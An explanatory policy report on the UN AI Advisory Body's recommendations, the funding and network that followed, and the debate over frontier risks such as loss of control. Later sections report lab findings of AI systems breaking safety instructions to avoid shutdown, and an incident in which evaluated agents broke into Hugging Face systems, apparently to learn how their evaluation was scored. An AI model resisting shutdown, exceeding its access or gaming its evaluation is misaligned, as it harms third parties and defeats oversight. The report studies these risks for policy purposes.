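UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy, in September 2024, the same month as the Advisory Body's final report. In it, they agreed to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but not a fund. Instead, paragraph 63 called for a report on ways to pay for AI capacity, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. Governments wanted "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the Advisory Body's proposed fund into account and complemented existing UN funds, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the Compact.

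The proposal for a fund had become a request for a report on options, and the word "voluntary" meant that no one would be obliged to pay. The UN lists the task as completed because Guterres delivered the report in July 2025.

In the text, governments promised partnerships on training and on access to open models, data and compute, but they did not create the network the Advisory Body had proposed. They also asked the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance for development, a broader subject than AI training data, and report to the General Assembly by its 81st session, which opened in September 2026. The talks do not appear to have produced a global framework for training data like the one the Advisory Body proposed. Data governance is also short of money. *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), the annual report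 of the Digital Cooperation Fund, an existing UN fund, lists it among five areas open to donors, and it was the only one not active.

### The network opens

Guterres revived the idea of the network in his 2025 report, asking governments to consider creating "centres for exchange and cooperation" and offering them to a UN-supported network. Saudi Arabia and Kenya took this up at an event during that year's General Assembly, as Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* reported.

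The Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026. Representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed its framework, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). Twelve days later, Guterres said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026).

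The network's members include a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, which had already trained officials and researchers from developing countries in AI ethics and security. Another member is ICAIRE, a UNESCO-sponsored research centre in Riyadh, which the Saudi newspaper Okaz names as one of the network's originators. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, is the first German research institute to join. Institutions from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean also took part in the launch. The United Nations University runs a separate AI network, which it started in April 2024, before the final report. The university reported that this network had 124 members from 36 countries, 72 per cent of them from the global South.

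The network proposed in recommendation 4 now exists, about six months later than the interim report's timetable allowed. It plans to develop training programmes, share knowledge and "promote open computing infrastructure". Promoting infrastructure is much less than the pooled computing time that the Advisory Body proposed, and the launch announcement gives no figures for compute, money or trainees. The network was easier to start than the fund partly because a government can join by offering an institute that it already pays for. This also favours countries with strong institutes, so the poorest countries may mostly receive courses that others designed.

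### A fund without money

Guterres kept asking for the fund. In September 2025, he told governments that he would soon begin consultations on setting it up, according to the United Nations. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion, the top of his earlier range, and said this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN Geneva, 2026). In July he promised recommendations for the fund "soon". *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026), which covers a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, still describes the fund as something he "has proposed". No government, company or foundation appears to have publicly pledged money to it, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

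The Digital Cooperation Fund gives an idea of how much donors have been willing to give for similar UN work. It had $8.6 million in total commitments by March 2026, less than one per cent of even the smaller sum that Guterres suggested. The donors are nine governments, including Germany, Italy, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, and three philanthropic organisations, including the Gates Foundation. The fund's AI work has supported negotiations and meetings, but does not include buying computers for poor countries. The fund is now raising money for the scientific panel and for delegates' travel.

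Guterres also proposed less conventional sources, including donations by large technology platforms of between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion at those rates would require between $2 trillion and $10 trillion of transactions. His model was the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. But that charge is compulsory where governments impose it, and the more than $2.5 billion it has raised since 2006 is less than Guterres wants for AI at the start. He also suggested that creditors could cancel debt if the debtor country spent an equivalent amount on AI. Such a swap frees no money if the country could not have repaid the debt, and it may divert spending from clinics or schools.

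Larger sums have been announced elsewhere. A summit on AI in Africa resolved in 2025 to create a $60 billion fund, and the European Union launched €200 billion of AI investment. Guterres cautioned that several such announcements lacked clear sources of money. He wrote that even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries in other regions might still get nothing from recent initiatives.

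### The United States, China and developing countries

The United States and China have both supported AI for development in principle. The United States led a General Assembly resolution on safe AI in March 2024, which had more than 120 co-sponsors (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). China led one on capacity-building in July 2024. The Digital Cooperation Fund lists neither country among its donors.

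The United States has preferred its own programmes. *Project proposal for the “Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI (PGIAI)” initiative*, a notice from Turkey's higher education council (YÖK), describes a US State Department scheme with $10 million for closing the gap in access to AI, including through computing credits. In September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to take central control of AI. A voluntary fund for computers and training would not amount to central control, so his statement does not rule out a US contribution, but it makes one look unlikely.

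China nominated a centre for the network, and its diplomat at the launch said that China supports AI governance "within the UN framework" (Hunan Provincial Government, *China Attends Launch of Global AI Capacity Development Network*, 2026). The same month, China launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 signatory countries. China can therefore offer training and technology through the UN or outside it, and its support for the network does not show that it will pay into a fund that others would help to control.

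The G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, has long pressed richer countries to help pay for new technology. The Compact included only a request for voluntary funding options. Saudi Arabia and Kenya, both members of the group, got further by starting a network that needed no new fund.

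## Whether the stress on opportunity and equity crowded out frontier risks

Three of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations were about sharing AI's benefits. None dealt mainly with frontier risks, severe harms from the most capable AI systems, such as loss of human control or help with mass-casualty weapons. Some critics think the Advisory Body neglected AI's most serious dangers, while others think it was too timid about inequality.

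### What the reports said about losing control

The risk chapter of the interim report has one sentence on uncontrollable AI, in paragraph 29. After discussing autonomous weapons and biometric surveillance by police, the UN advisers noted "concern about uncontrollable or uncontainable AI", which might even threaten humanity's existence. They added that people disagree about whether and how to assess such threats. Two paragraphs later they invoked the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, but applied it to AI risks in general.

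The Advisory Body thought a complete list of risks would be "a fool's errand", so it made a table that sorted risks by who or what is vulnerable. The final report has a revised version, which covers individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. The aim is to identify who is at risk, where, and who should be accountable. For children, this leads to practical measures, such as compulsory assessments of how an AI system affects them. The approach is less useful for a disaster that would hit everyone, because knowing who is vulnerable then gives little guidance on how to prevent it. Neither version of the table lists loss of control over AI. Both mention chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, but only as examples of harm to individuals.

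The UN AI Advisory Body wrote in its final report that it had focused on "near-term opportunities and risks". It mentioned extinction only in a line of the summary and in its closing pages on institutions. In those pages, it recalled meeting people who expect boundless opportunities and people who fear unemployment or even extinction, and said it did not know what the future would bring.

Other passages concern frontier risks without using the term. The Advisory Body wrote that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs. It urged governments to keep powerful and potentially autonomous systems away from criminals and terrorists. It also wanted the new UN dialogue on AI to make risk thresholds and safety frameworks an early priority.

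### Whether to create an international AI agency

The Advisory Body's terms of reference included considering an international agency for AI, and the Body decided not to recommend one for the time being. It wrote that the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little desire for an expensive new organisation.

The Advisory Body still sketched what an agency might do, such as setting safety standards, investigating incidents and checking that countries keep their promises. Its best-known comparison was with the International Atomic Energy Agency, through which countries get help using nuclear technology for power, farming and medicine in return for guaranteeing not to turn it into weapons. The Advisory Body conceded that this arrangement is hard to copy for AI. Weaponised AI, unlike nuclear weapons, may be cheap to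 build and easy to hide. States control much of the nuclear material, but companies as well as states have the most powerful AI systems.

The Advisory Body then named developments that could justify reopening the question:

- the prospect of someone developing uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which it said were absent from the systems of 2024.

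These triggers are vague. The Advisory Body set no test for any of them and gave nobody the job of declaring that one had occurred. It left the decision to member states and suggested that experts keep watch in the meantime. It also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge, which was a good reason to define the triggers more precisely.

### What 348 experts feared

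The Advisory Body's main evidence on priorities was the risk pulse check, a survey of 348 experts from 68 countries that the UN technology envoy's office ran from 13 to 25 May 2024. Half were nationals of countries in the Western group. The experts rated how concerned they were, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. The table shows eight of the 14.

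| Harm from AI | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, all other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 |
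| Harm to workers | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous actions | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

The item on unintended autonomous actions gave loss of human control and deceptive behaviour by AI agents as examples. Its low score supports the Advisory Body's priorities only for the 18 months the survey asked about, which ended in November 2025. Someone who feared a loss of control in 2030 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". The survey also had no separate item for mass-casualty weapons. The item on malicious use by non-state actors, which worried 72 per cent of respondents, would include both terrorists who used AI to make such a weapon and ordinary criminals.

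Respondents from outside the Western group were more worried about unintended autonomous actions than Western respondents were, which complicates the view that frontier risk is a rich-country concern. The averages for Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean were all about 3.3. Part of the gap reflects a general tendency among non-Western respondents to give higher ratings, which they did on 12 of the 14 items. But the gap on this item was a third of a point, the second largest in the survey, compared with an average gap of about 0.13.

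They still ranked unintended autonomous actions 13th out of 14. Of the 173, 38 lived in Western-group countries, so their answers may not represent expert opinion in their home regions. On this evidence, experts from poorer regions worried about loss of control at least as much as Western experts did, though other risks worried them more.

### The case that frontier risks got too little attention

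Few published critics have directly accused the Advisory Body of neglecting frontier risks. The Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* is the clearest such criticism, signed by 17 researchers at Oxford and New York University, including the philosophers Bradford Saad and Toby Ord. They objected that paragraph 29 of the interim report presents existential risk only as something people are concerned about, calls it a possibility, and then raises doubts about assessing it. They also said it was missing from places where it belonged, including the vulnerability table and the section on emergency responses.

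The signatories' argument does not depend on extinction being likely. Experts disagree about the probability, but governments prepare for pandemics and nuclear war despite uncertainty about those too. An irreversible harm deserves more caution than a repairable one. The signatories asked the Advisory Body to make precaution a guiding principle, hold expert consultations on existential risk, and recommend that governments rehearse their response to an AI emergency. In one of their scenarios, an AI system departs from its intended behaviour and starts launching cyberattacks. The Advisory Body kept its five guiding principles in the final report and did not add precaution.

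In the Advisory Body's defence, a UN body has to begin with what governments can agree on, and in 2024 they did not agree about existential risk. The Advisory Body also proposed a scientific panel and a forum for reporting serious incidents, which are sensible first steps even for someone mainly worried about loss of control. The need for agreement explains the lack of an agency better than it explains the vague triggers for creating one, which the Advisory Body could have made more precise without disadvantaging anyone.

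The stress on opportunity was probably not the main reason the Advisory Body neglected frontier risks. The Body wrote at length about disinformation, children and autonomous weapons, so it had room for risks, and almost three times as many people answered its survey on harms as its survey on benefits. Its decision to concentrate on the next year or two mattered more, because it made loss of control look remote. That would have happened even if the report had never mentioned the SDGs.

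### Splitting the work between two bodies

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) proposed that the UN assess AI's broad effects while a separate body assessed the most advanced systems. The paper came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School held two months before the Advisory Body's final report.

The UN's assessment would cover benefits as well as risks, and governments would help to write it, as they do for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where 195 governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line. The other body would consist mainly of independent scientists and would report every year on advanced AI alone. It would continue the work that a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio began with a report commissioned by the UK government in 2023.

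Pouget and colleagues wanted two bodies because a narrow scope and a broad scope each have drawbacks. A report on advanced AI alone would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, including China, France and low-income countries. Ireland's representative had already complained that the tone of the UK-led report was "excessively negative". A broad report would win more support, but it would be slower and give governments more to argue about, which might weaken its findings on risk. An IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, which is far too long for a technology that changes every few months.

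The drawback is that most countries might have little say in the assessment with the most serious implications for them. They might not trust its findings, particularly if rich countries used them to justify restricting technology. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such institutions lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. Pouget and colleagues partly addressed this concern by asking for wider membership than the UK-led report had, and for experts who would work with both bodies.

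### Equity as a condition of safety

The UN AI Advisory Body held that fairness and safety go together. It argued that rules on AI must cover the whole world to prevent arms races, stop countries from competing through lax safety standards, and catch incidents that cross borders. It had asked for "universal buy-in" in its interim report for the same reason. Governments are more likely to enforce rules that they helped write and that benefit them. The Advisory Body therefore thought a future agreement on "red lines" for AI might include shared research and benefits, much like the nuclear bargain.

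One objection is that very few countries build frontier AI, so an agreement between the United States and China could cover most of its development and might take much less time than one among all UN members. The Advisory Body could answer that this advantage will shrink as the technology spreads, and that developers could escape the agreement by moving to a country left out of it.

A more serious weakness is that the Advisory Body's proposed network and fund would share benefits without obliging the leading developers to accept any limits. The network and fund would give countries training and computing power, and the fund would also pay for safety testing. Sharing these benefits may build goodwill for a later agreement on such limits.

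### Access to AI without control over it

Other critics complain that the promises on equity were too weak. In *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's “Governing AI for Humanity”*, Timcke (2024) wrote that the final report gave less prominence than the first draft to the concentration of power and the technological gap between countries. Timcke also thought that leaving out weapons was a significant error. That is only partly fair, because the Advisory Body urged governments to pursue a treaty on autonomous weapons, though none of its seven recommendations covers them.

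Bradley McNeil extended this argument in Tech Policy Press in July 2026. A domestic company can build a data centre at home and still fill it with Nvidia chips, rely on Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud and run OpenAI's models. The country then has more AI but not necessarily more control over it. McNeil expects a global fund to deepen this dependence if much of the fund consists of in-kind contributions from big technology companies.

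McNeil concedes that the UN has no power to redistribute control of AI. A government that depends on others for AI is also arguably better off with its own experts, since it can then compare suppliers and refuse a bad contract. Spreading control of the most capable models also carries risks that its advocates need to address. The researchers who signed the Global Priorities Institute submission pointed out that nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, even if users remove its safeguards.

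### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the General Assembly set up the scientific panel that the Advisory Body had recommended. The Advisory Body's other main proposal for discussing risk, a regular dialogue among governments, became the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) called arduous.

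The Panel's experts come from every region and cover opportunities and risks together, and their findings do not need UN approval. Bengio, who led the UK-commissioned report, co-chairs it with Maria Ressa of the Philippines. Pouget and colleagues had recommended a different design and feared that a scientist-led UN panel could dilute the content on risk and lose the political weight that comes from involving governments.

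Equity gets a large share of the United Nations panel's preliminary report of July 2026, but this has not so far kept the Panel from writing more bluntly about loss of control than the Advisory Body did. Four of the report's eight main findings concern who builds AI, who benefits from it, who can influence it, and what countries need in order to use it. Only one is specifically about AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. Yet the Panel says plainly in the executive summary that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The section on uses in science, health, education and farming runs to about two pages, and the one on security, systems and the environment to about three.

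The co-chairs emphasised different things when they released the UN scientific panel's preliminary report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Bengio said science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, while Ressa warned that the forces driving AI forward are not the ones that will deliver its benefits. The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later, and its central question, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), was whether AI can benefit all of humanity safely, fairly and without catastrophic harm.

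### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mostly, it appears, to learn how the evaluation was scored.

The Panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, quotes Bengio on how people could lose control of an AI system that has a goal its developers did not intend, can act on it, and works in surroundings that do not stop it. Bengio said all three conditions had now come together outside a laboratory. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and it considered neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. But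 it found that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents today.

This strengthens the case that Saad and the other signatories made. The incident came 22 months after the final report and resembled their scenario of a system that departs from its intended behaviour and launches cyberattacks. It also suggests that loss of control belonged among the near-term risks, or close to them. The Panel's findings arguably meet the Advisory Body's first trigger, which required only the "prospect" of uncontrollable or uncontainable systems, though no UN body appears to have said so.

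Virginia Dignum, a former member of the Advisory Body, thinks the Panel has overcorrected. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem of misaligned models, and sidelined the established remedy of holding companies liable. Both explanations can be true, because a company can be at fault for leaving its test systems poorly secured even if the agents inside them pursued goals that nobody gave them. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent a repeat, but they would still lack the methods to control such agents.

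The incident also gives some support to the Advisory Body's view that safety depends on equity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that a local failure of AI agents could spread across borders. It had already found, in its July report, that most countries depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. For safety, equity in the capacity to test AI therefore matters more than a larger share of its benefits. The global fund that was meant to pay for testing tools, among other things, has no money.

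Governments will next discuss these questions together at the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Panel's next annual report will inform the meeting, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends that the Dialogue's new co-chairs structure the meeting around the Panel's work. Doing so would put loss of control on the agenda alongside the AI divide.
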